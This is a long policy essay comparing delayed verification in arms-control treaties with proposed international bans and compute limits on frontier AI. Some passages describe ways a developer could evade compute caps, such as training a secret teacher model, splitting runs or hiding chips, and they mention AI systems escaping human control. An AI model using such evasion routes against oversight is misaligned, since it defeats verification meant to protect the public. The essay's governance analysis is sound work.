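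Verification has not prevented all cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, handed over some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and kept part of its programme. But OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had carried out several chemical attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The Soviet Union faced no comparable penalty after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

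Verification of the test-ban treaty has developed decades ahead of the ban itself. Seismologists from many countries began work in Geneva in 1976 on a detection network, which they tried out in worldwide exercises. The treaty requires the system to be ready when the ban enters into force, so the CTBTO started building it right after signature in 1996. About nine-tenths of the 337 planned stations and laboratories now work, and the network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017.

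The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. By the end of 2025, 178 states had ratified it, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, but nine specific states, including China, Russia and the United States, must still do so before it takes effect. Until then, nobody can demand an on-site inspection. The five nuclear-weapon states have observed a moratorium on explosive tests since 1996, so the treaty may restrain them without binding them. Still, a finished verification system has not persuaded the holdouts to ratify in 30 years.

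### Banning weapons that nobody had deployed

Some bans have no verification because nobody thought it worth the effort. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit. It allows visits to stations on the Moon but provides no way to inspect satellites. Neither superpower gave up much by accepting the ban, because ground-launched missiles were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control.

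The Soviet Union tested the limits of the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. From the late 1960s it deployed a missile designed to send its warhead partway round the Earth before bringing it down. The United States chose not to call this a violation, since the warhead would not complete an orbit and the tests carried no nuclear weapon. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied it, and no inspector can check the claim. Russia then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. If the Americans are right, the ban held for over fifty years and then came under pressure when a military use appeared.

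Blinding lasers are the other example. In 1995, when a few armies were close to fielding laser weapons that could permanently blind soldiers, states added a protocol against them to an existing convention on inhumane weapons. Shortly before, the United States had cancelled one of its laser programmes and a Chinese company had offered a blinding laser for sale. The protocol entered into force in 1998. It bans the use and transfer of such lasers, but not their development or possession, and it has no inspections. There has been no confirmed use in war since.

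The protocol on blinding lasers has had a good result, but it was easy to comply with. The weapons offered little that ordinary ones did not, the injuries horrified the public, and armies could keep lasers for aiming and dazzling. Battlefield use would also show up in hospitals. None of this applies to a nuclear arsenal kept in bunkers as a deterrent.

### The delays compared

In the table, "in force" means the date when the ban began to bind its first members.

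| Treaty | Ban in force | Checks available | Delay | What happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (weapons in orbit) | 1967 | None for satellites | 59 years so far | No known violation; American allegations against Russia since 2024 |
| NPT, declared material | 1970 | Model agreement 1971; first in force 1972 | 1–2 years | Some states left without safeguards for longer |
| NPT, undeclared activity | 1970 | Additional protocol, 1997 | 27 years | Iraq's secret programme |
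| BWC | 1975 | None | 51 years so far | Soviet and South African programmes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | From the start | None | Before the ban, Iraq used gas |
| Blinding lasers | 1998 | None | 28 years so far | No confirmed use |
| Test-ban treaty | Not in force | Network built from the late 1990s | Checks came first | Tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had signed |
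| TPNW, civilian nuclear material | 2021 | IAEA safeguards, mostly decades old | None for most members | No known breach |
| TPNW, weapons programmes | 2021 | None | Nearly 6 years so far | No nuclear-armed member to check |

A long delay in verification did not always do harm, but it did when a member already had a weapons programme, or the means and motive to start one. Iraq and the Soviet Union used treaty membership as cover. The TPNW has no such member yet, which explains its clean record better than the strength of its text does.

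### Who has joined the TPNW, and who has stayed away

The treaty has kept growing, but more slowly. It had 69 parties by November 2023, according to the United Nations' *Second Meeting of State Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023), whose figures imply 65 at the first meeting in June 2022. The total reached 73 by February 2025, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Only Ghana and Tonga have joined since.

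The Ban Monitor compares how quickly states have joined the TPNW with how quickly they joined the NPT and the biological, chemical and test-ban treaties. The TPNW fell behind all four during the COVID-19 pandemic, about three and a half years after it opened for signature, and still has fewer members than any of them had at the same age. Since then its membership has followed roughly the same curve as that of the BWC and the NPT. Both eventually became almost universal, but Washington and Moscow backed the NPT and pressed their allies to join it, whereas they work against the TPNW.

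At the end of 2025, the TPNW had 74 parties, and all but one also belonged to the other four treaties. The exception was Palestine, which is outside the test-ban treaty. Because the TPNW's members are mostly states that join all such treaties, its membership is a poor measure of changed behaviour.

Votes in the UN General Assembly have shifted slightly more, and persuasion seems to work on governments that had little to give up. The number of undecided states fell from 17 in 2023 to 13 in 2025, as countries such as Kyrgyzstan and South Sudan began to support the treaty. The number opposed stayed at 44 between 2024 and 2025, including all nine nuclear-armed states and 31 of the 33 umbrella states.

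The presence of observers was the best sign that the treaty had influence inside nuclear alliances. Germany and Norway, both NATO members, attended meetings as observers without joining the treaty. In March 2025, none of the 31 states that oppose the treaty and rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection attended. Dagsavisen's *Norge uteblir fra FN-møte om atomvåpenforbud* (2025) quotes the Norwegian state secretary Eivind Vad Petersson, who said that allies had to stand together because of Russia's war in Ukraine and that the decision to stay away applied only to that year. Some allies and the opposition at home had criticized Norway for attending earlier meetings.

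UA.News' *Japan declines observer role at UN nuclear conference* reports that Japan also stayed away from the 2026 review conference because it considers American nuclear protection necessary. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, may review the country's policy of not allowing nuclear weapons on its territory.

Observing has led sympathetic states to join the treaty. Gabon attended as an observer in 2025 and signed in September 2026. Some of the 46 observers at the review conference may also join, but their number is not evidence that the umbrella states are returning.

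### Money and public opinion

Campaigners hoped that banks and pension funds would drop companies that make nuclear weapons once a treaty had declared the weapons illegal, and some have done so. In January 2018, six months after the vote in New York to adopt the treaty, ABP, the Dutch civil servants' pension fund and one of the largest in Europe, announced that it would sell its holdings in such companies, citing changes in society at home and internationally.

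The treaty may have influenced ABP, since the fund acted soon after it and in a country where campaigners had worked on the issue for years. But Norway's state oil fund had excluded nuclear weapon makers more than a decade earlier, so investors could reach the same decision without a treaty. ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX publish lists of the institutions that still finance these companies, and the sums total hundreds of billions of dollars. Many of the companies also make civilian aircraft or conventional arms and can easily find other investors. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several European funds have relaxed their rules on defence companies.

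No one has shown that divestment raised the cost of a warhead or slowed a programme. Governments pay for nuclear weapons through contracts that last for decades, so a contractor whose shares fall still has its customer. Divestment may matter more for its effect on how respectable the weapons seem, since a pension fund that classes them with cluster munitions signals to its members that both are unacceptable.

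Survey experiments give better evidence on persuasion because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. In a 2020 study, Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog surveyed about 1,300 people in Japan. Some respondents read arguments against the treaty or learned that others opposed it, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who read neither. About three-quarters of the Japanese public supported joining the treaty, fewer than a fifth opposed it, and the messages did not create a majority against it.

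A second experiment by the same researchers tested official US arguments on about 1,200 people in the United States. Support also started high there, but messages against the treaty could weaken it. A survey in the Netherlands found that people were more willing to join the treaty if NATO allies and nuclear-armed states also joined. Such support is broad but conditional, and a government that wants to stay out has arguments that can reduce it.

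An experiment that divides 1,300 people into four equal groups could easily miss a small effect, because chance alone can produce differences of up to about seven percentage points between two groups when support is near 75%. More importantly, these experiments measure how people react to a few sentences about the treaty, not whether the treaty has changed opinion since 2017. Measuring that change would require answers to the same questions from before 2017. Most respondents have probably never heard of the treaty, and in Japan opposition to nuclear weapons goes back to 1945.

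Public support has also not become policy. Japan is the clearest case. A large majority there supports the treaty, but the government has not even observed a meeting. Voters in Japan and elsewhere rarely choose a party based on this issue.

### What changed in the arsenals

The number of warheads available for military use reached its lowest point, 9,272, in 2017, the year the conference adopted the treaty. By early 2026 it had risen by 473, or about 5%. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in April 2026 that warheads were increasing "for the first time in decades", according to The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026). The Ban Monitor's figures support this claim only if he meant usable warheads, because the total fell slightly in 2025.

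The treaty did not cause this growth. The governments concerned cite each other as the reason, and the plans to modernise American and Russian forces date from before 2017. The growth does not prove the ban failed either, since its supporters never expected it to remove warheads in its first decade. But stigma should affect budgets and official language first, and both have become more favourable to nuclear weapons. The Ban Monitor finds that many umbrella states have expanded their part in nuclear exercises since 2022.

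Good verification did not keep New START's limits in force. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The TPNW, which has no warhead inspectors, has outlasted New START, partly because it has no end date and does not bind any state with warheads.

The NPT has also had setbacks. In May 2026 its review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time running, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Negotiators had already deleted a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. The TPNW's members reached consensus at their own conference seven months later, but no nuclear-armed state attended.

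Some effects clearly come from the treaty. It led to a regular meeting at which 75 governments discuss how to verify disarmament, a scientific panel to advise them and a UN programme under the treaty to match test victims with donors. Every member is also bound not to host nuclear weapons or help others keep them, and a later government would have to withdraw before doing either.

Melissa Parke's claim that the 2026 conference influenced nuclear powers is harder to accept. Parke, who leads ICAN, made it at the end of the conference, citing a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a French law that widened compensation for test victims, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Both came within days of the conference. But veterans and Polynesian communities had campaigned in those countries for decades, and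 neither government attended, so the conference may at most have affected the timing.

No change since 2017 in any state's arsenal, doctrine or hosting of foreign weapons can fairly be attributed to the treaty. The treaty may have a slower effect on what voters and officials find acceptable, but nine years of data cannot confirm or exclude it.

### When checks followed the ban

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the only case in which verification was added after a ban, and it was added twice. The BWC is the obvious comparison, since both treaties began in the same decade, had the same two powerful sponsors and later had a major scandal. Four differences between them seem to have mattered.

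The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) named an inspector and set deadlines, so a state that delayed its safeguards agreement broke a rule that others could cite. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) did neither, so members could block inspections without breaking any rule.

The IAEA already existed, and its board could approve stronger inspections without amending the NPT. States that disliked the additional protocol could decline it without stopping others from adopting it. The BWC's members tried to write one binding protocol for all of them by consensus, so one powerful government's objection was enough to end the work. The convention's secretariat still has only four staff, which the 2025 draft report would raise to seven. The OPCW employs several hundred people.

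The two superpowers wanted nuclear inspections partly because the inspectors would go to other countries. A biological weapons protocol would have sent inspectors to American defence laboratories and drug companies, and the United States rejected it for that reason among others.

Fissile material is easier to account for than microbes. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the result with a reactor's records, but a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a single vial. This makes biological verification harder, but it does not fully explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system at all, since a right to investigate suspicious outbreaks would not depend on counting bacteria.

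Both secret programmes caused a scandal, but Iraq's led to stronger nuclear inspections within six years, while the Soviet one led to seven years of talks that failed. Discovering a violation gives a treaty's members a chance to add checks, but they can use it only if they have an institution able to act and no major power is determined to stop them.

The comparison covers only two treaties, so it cannot show which difference mattered most, but it gives some idea of where the TPNW stands. For nuclear material, the TPNW relies on the same agency as the NPT, with similar deadlines. For warheads and weapons plants, it is more like the BWC, because it names no inspector and sets no date for choosing one unless an armed state joins.

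The TPNW's members have less reason than the BWC's to obstruct verification out of self-interest, because hardly any of them would have to open a laboratory or factory to the inspections they are designing. Article 10 also allows two-thirds of them to adopt an amendment, though it would bind only the states that ratified it. But they lack a powerful government that wants verification. The NPT had two from the beginning, while the TPNW may not have one until a nuclear-armed state decides to disarm and wants others to believe it.

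## What proposed AI bans say about verification

The negotiators of the TPNW roughly agreed on what a nuclear weapon was, and IAEA inspectors were already checking most countries' nuclear material. Campaigners who want to ban the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, have neither advantage. Companies train these systems on thousands of specialised chips, which no international agency counts, and governments have not agreed on how to decide which systems are too dangerous to build. Proposals to limit frontier AI have nevertheless multiplied since 2025, and they differ sharply over when verification would begin.

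### A ban with conditions for lifting it

The best-known call to prohibit first is one sentence long. An American non-profit organised it and released it on 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until two conditions are met:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"; and
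- support outside science, in the form of "strong public buy-in".

A note above the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among the first to sign, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute has since counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō.

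The statement does not specify who would impose the ban, which activities count as development, how anyone would detect violations, what would happen to violators, or who would decide whether the two conditions have been met. The TPNW deferred much less, since it listed the banned acts and gave the IAEA a role from the start.

These omissions are reasonable in a public appeal, and they probably helped Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, to sign the same sentence. The TPNW is permanent, so its members only need to know whether a state is complying. The conditions for lifting an AI ban also require somebody to judge that building the system has become safe, and scientists would have to agree on this before anyone was allowed to build one.

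The second condition is no easier to apply. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. Polls could one day also measure support for lifting the ban, but someone would have to choose the question, the countries and the percentage that counts as strong support.

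### Bills in Washington and London

Legislators have since written the idea into two bills. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also covers systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

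The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence first and create the regulator afterwards. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor advanced systems and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Companies would have to pause all advanced AI development until the department had rules and a review process. The pause makes the delay less risky, because regulators could more easily detect that a company was still training large models than judge whether a model was superintelligent. A national government can also rely on its police and courts in the meantime, whereas treaty members have no equivalent for enforcing a ban on each other. Violators of the act could face up to 20 years in prison.

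The definition may cause more trouble than the delay. To meet it, a system only has to match people across a broad range of tasks, and a court might find that some existing systems already do. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities become unacceptable. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January.

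According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the British bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can seriously damage national security through its ability to displace, circumvent or neutralise human authorities. Officials could hardly confirm that a system fits this definition before someone built it. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources and inputs that developers would need. The IAEA similarly tracks plutonium and enriched uranium instead of searching for finished bombs.

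The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach. The second reading was set for 13 November. Private members' bills rarely become law, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to get much further without government backing.

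Both bills would make an international ban a national policy goal, but neither bill's summary explains how countries would verify each other's compliance. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, would start with bilateral agreements. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that slowing development would not remove the danger.

### Inspections as part of the ban

The most detailed proposal takes the opposite approach to the TPNW and makes verification "a key part of the agreement". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with commentary, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. Scher and colleagues emphasise verification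 because they assume that the United States and China would lead the coalition and would not trust each other.

**The ban.** The draft limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations):

- above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is prohibited;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and the authorities monitor the training;
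- below 10²² FLOP, developers need neither.

The draft's upper limit is low enough that it would ban new training runs of a size that companies had already completed by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computing it takes to produce a dangerous system. Parties could change the thresholds later.

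**Computing hardware.** Parties would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and move large groups of chips into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside these facilities.

The hardware limit and the training thresholds do not quite match. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore easily evade the approval rule, but breaking the outright ban with one would be slow.

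Intelligence and police agencies would look for hidden chips by tracking supply chains and electricity use and following up tips from whistleblowers, and could request challenge inspections. Inspectors inside the facilities, who would have continuous physical access at first, would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Parties would also develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

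The draft agreement makes verification one of the parties' obligations. A government that kept 1,000 H100s in an unmonitored building would be in breach even if it never trained a model on them. Under the TPNW, by contrast, inspections of an armed member's warheads are deferred until its elimination plan. The draft postpones some verification measures, because the on-chip devices do not exist yet in the form it needs and parties would need time to find chips already sold. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged path toward the full agreement. But once the agreement began, the parties would have to accept inspection by whatever methods were available at the time.

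The checks on research are much weaker. Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same computing power, so a cap on computing alone would not stop progress. The draft would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and it relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. Theoretical work can't be detected through electricity use. Verifying this ban would be about as hard as verifying the TPNW's testing ban under Cuba's broad reading, which includes computer simulations.

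**States outside the agreement.** Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without making others do so, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. The draft therefore cannot wait decades for holdouts to change their minds, as the TPNW does. Its coalition would offer newcomers security and access to AI infrastructure, restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and use sanctions and visa bans against states that refused. As a last resort, it would "disrupt" their work.

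That goes far beyond the TPNW, whose members can only encourage others to join. A state that had never accepted the limits could regard disruption as an attack and make the usual legal argument that a treaty binds only its parties. The plan depends on the United States and China being strong enough and alarmed enough to ignore that objection.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and they list drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead in AI and the risk that inspections leak sensitive information. When they wrote the draft, they believed it would be technically sufficient if implemented then, but they warned that better AI or new development methods could weaken it.

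### Building the checks before any limit

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI paper, came out six months before the draft treaty and proposes preparing for a halt before imposing one. It calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery to stop dangerous AI work on demand. Governments might later use it to impose a halt that could last decades. The paper argues that people who disagree about whether to stop should still agree that humanity needs the ability to stop.

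In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond human control. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical means and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The full text is in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August.

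The letter described in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, asks for help in building tools to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary. It does not call for a slowdown now. It also does not mention inspections, though some signatories did. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted governments to build the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination", even if they never use it. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the same preparations might be needed for a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

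The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes jointly build the technical capacity for them.

Preparing verification first would avoid the TPNW's worst case, in which an armed state joins before anyone is ready to inspect it. It would also let people who reject a ban work with people who want one. The risk is that the tools are finished but the limit never follows, as has happened so far with the test-ban treaty. Meanwhile, companies would keep training larger models. Wolfe wrote that many experts think an explosive acceleration is plausible within two years, half the time it took to prepare the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors.

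Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it understated the danger. He doubted that security measures and oversight would help against machines that improve themselves. His objection applies more to the letter's description of the risk than to its request, since the kind of halt he wants would need the same measures.

Amodei supports inspections but not a ban. On 30 November he published an outline for American legislation that would place independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", let the government block unsafe models, and possibly require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield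 of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so official approval could reassure people without making them safer. A ban that defines superintelligence by its abilities has the same problem, which is the main argument for limiting something countable, such as chips.

### Fixing the exit terms later

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes another way to defer a hard question. A cap on training compute applies from the start, and a new organisation has five years to write the conditions for raising it. These conditions cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. If the parties cannot agree on them, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

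Finke's proposal borrows its structure from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which states agreed to study the problem before they accepted limits on emissions. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that order, so the limits come first and the standard for relaxing them comes later. This resembles the TPNW, which leaves a difficult standard to a later body, but Finke's proposal adds a deadline.

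Finke examines several standards for lifting a ban. A panel of experts could judge whether the risk had fallen, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the panel. An absence of accidents would be easy to observe, but it would not show that more powerful systems were safe, and somebody who wanted to keep the ban could stage an accident. A fixed expiry date would be the easiest to verify, but companies could spend the waiting time preparing to race. Finke ranks accuracy first, respect for sovereignty second, and ease of verification third.

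Extending the agreement past its five-year limit apparently requires the parties' consent, so a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and let the agreement lapse. Under the 2025 statement, the ban would stay until its conditions were met, so a single cautious group of scientists might keep it in place for decades. Negotiators would probably fight harder over whether the ban ends or continues by default than over the conditions.

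Finke also assumes that parties could not switch off each other's computers and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The paper leaves the checks on the cap to other researchers and notes that these checks might have little in common with those needed to lift it. The notice period for withdrawal is four months, compared with twelve under the TPNW, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build.

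Finke is also the only author in this debate who clearly discusses the TPNW. The paper includes it in a survey of treaties, but covers only its rules on duration and withdrawal and does not mention its lack of an inspectorate. No author appears to have cited the TPNW's deferred verification as a model or a warning for AI. The literature grows every month and may contain such a comparison, but none of the leading proposals depends on one.

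| Proposal | What would apply first | When checks would begin | Left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Ban | Not stated | Definition, enforcement, checks, who lifts the ban |
| Sanders and Casar | Ban, with a pause on advanced AI | Once the new department is running | Review rules, international agreements |
| British bill | Ban | When officials start monitoring precursors | International agreement |
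| Scher and colleagues | Training cap, chip rules and inspections together | At once | On-chip devices, changes to the thresholds |
| Finke | Training cap | Left to other proposals | Conditions for relaxing the cap, due in five years |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | No limit | Before any limit | Whether to impose a limit, and which |

### Where governments stand

No national government appeared to have proposed a binding ban on superintelligence by December 2026. The American and British bills came from individual legislators, and neither had its government's support.

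The United States has preferred voluntary measures. In June President Trump signed an order that set up a process through which companies may share models with the government before release. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among its terms. The auditors would check companies' conduct, but no law requires a company to stay in the accord. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the accord as mainly self-regulation.

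The United States and China are discussing AI, but not a ban. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this promise, so there is no agreed wording to check it against. Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That position rules out MIRI's draft for now, since the draft needs both countries as central participants.

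Other governments have asked for coordination without specifying limits. Leaders at the UN General Assembly called for restraint in September. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said that the urgency required practical solutions. In November UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to set up a multilateral framework with independent oversight by the end of 2027. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed creating an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

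That article summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. They want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union to admit AI companies to their markets only after mandatory testing and independent audits. Those governments could start without American or Chinese consent, because the companies want access to their customers. TPNW members have no comparable leverage over a state with nuclear weapons. But the audits would cover only systems that a company wanted to sell, so a developer could keep its most dangerous system for its own use without an audit.

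## Which checks on an AI ban could wait

If governments banned frontier AI soon, the ban would take effect before all its checks were ready, because some of the tools do not exist yet. The TPNW's members have had a similar gap since 2021 with little harm, because a warhead in a bunker will still be there when inspectors arrive. A check on an AI ban could wait if later work could recover what a late start missed.

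MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of research on the subject lists what a verifier would want to know: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the systems trained on them can do. The drafter's tasks come from that list and from the question of who does the verifying.

### Defining the banned system

The American and British bills define superintelligence by its abilities, which no inspector can measure before the system exists. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. That treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside, and inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions. AI has no equivalent test. Researchers can examine the inside of a neural network, but they have no method whose results all experts would accept.

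The word "superintelligence" has also become a problem. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, after the two leaders' September summit, the White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". American officials now use the phrase for AI in general. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US treasury secretary applies it to software that takes part in military decisions. A treaty that banned "superintelligence" without defining it could cover all AI or, more likely, whatever each government chose.

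The full definition can still wait. In the meantime, a treaty can ban something countable, such as training runs above a certain size, and add a test of abilities once scientists have one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that proving a developer stayed under a limit does not prove that the limit prevents the harm. Parties could enforce the limit while they debated whether it was the right one.

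A rule for what counts as one training run cannot wait. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey, lists ways around a limit that lacks such a rule. A developer could secretly train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that stays under the limit. Further training of a finished model usually takes less than 1% of the original computing, so it may not register. A developer could also split one run into many. The language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which would fit into 58 runs of 10²², the size below which Scher and colleagues would require no approval. If parties settled the rule two years late, they would have to decide whether runs that looked legal at the time had been violations.

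### Setting thresholds

Governments have some experience with computing thresholds for AI, but not for bans. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A 2023 US executive order required reports on very large training runs and computing clusters until the government revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on figures that companies reported themselves.

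Proposals for an AI ban set limits on training compute that differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) above 10²⁵, and Miotti and Aguirre, in separate plans from 2025, above 10²⁷. These figures come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compared eight proposals on behalf of the Existential Risk Observatory.

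The exact number can wait because parties can change it more easily than almost anything else in a treaty. But they need some number on the first day, or each government would apply its own. A model trained before they agreed on one would continue to exist, because its parameters fit on a few disks and no later rule could remove every copy.

Parties would also have to agree on whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. A ban aims to stop a certain level of ability, so its threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve and the same amount of compute produces more capable models. The EU's AI Act instead aims to single out the largest models, and Ansari reports advice to the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ because frontier training has grown so fast. The Act allows updates but sets no formula for them, and a treaty that copied this would need a new negotiation for every change.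 It would be safer for the threshold to fall by a fixed fraction each year unless the parties voted otherwise.

However, a lower threshold is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and they find that searches for hidden chips reach that point long before the other methods do.

### Recording chips and data centres

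*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, explains why most verification plans start with hardware. Training a frontier system requires enormous computing resources, and computing on that scale is detectable.

No government or agency keeps a complete register of AI chips. The best public count, summarised by Koopmanschap and Barten, comes from the research group Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch also identified the data centres that house about 15% of the 20.2 million chips.

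The chipmaker Nvidia has begun to record the locations of chips itself. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, from December 2026, reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about one in 200 of Epoch's total. Specialist cloud companies outside the United States must now install it. The tool supports inspections by the US Commerce Department, so China probably wouldn't accept it as a neutral register.

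A neutral register looks achievable. Ansari rates both the register and software that checks a chip's location as "near-term", meaning that they need engineering but no new science. The software measures how long the chip takes to respond to a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

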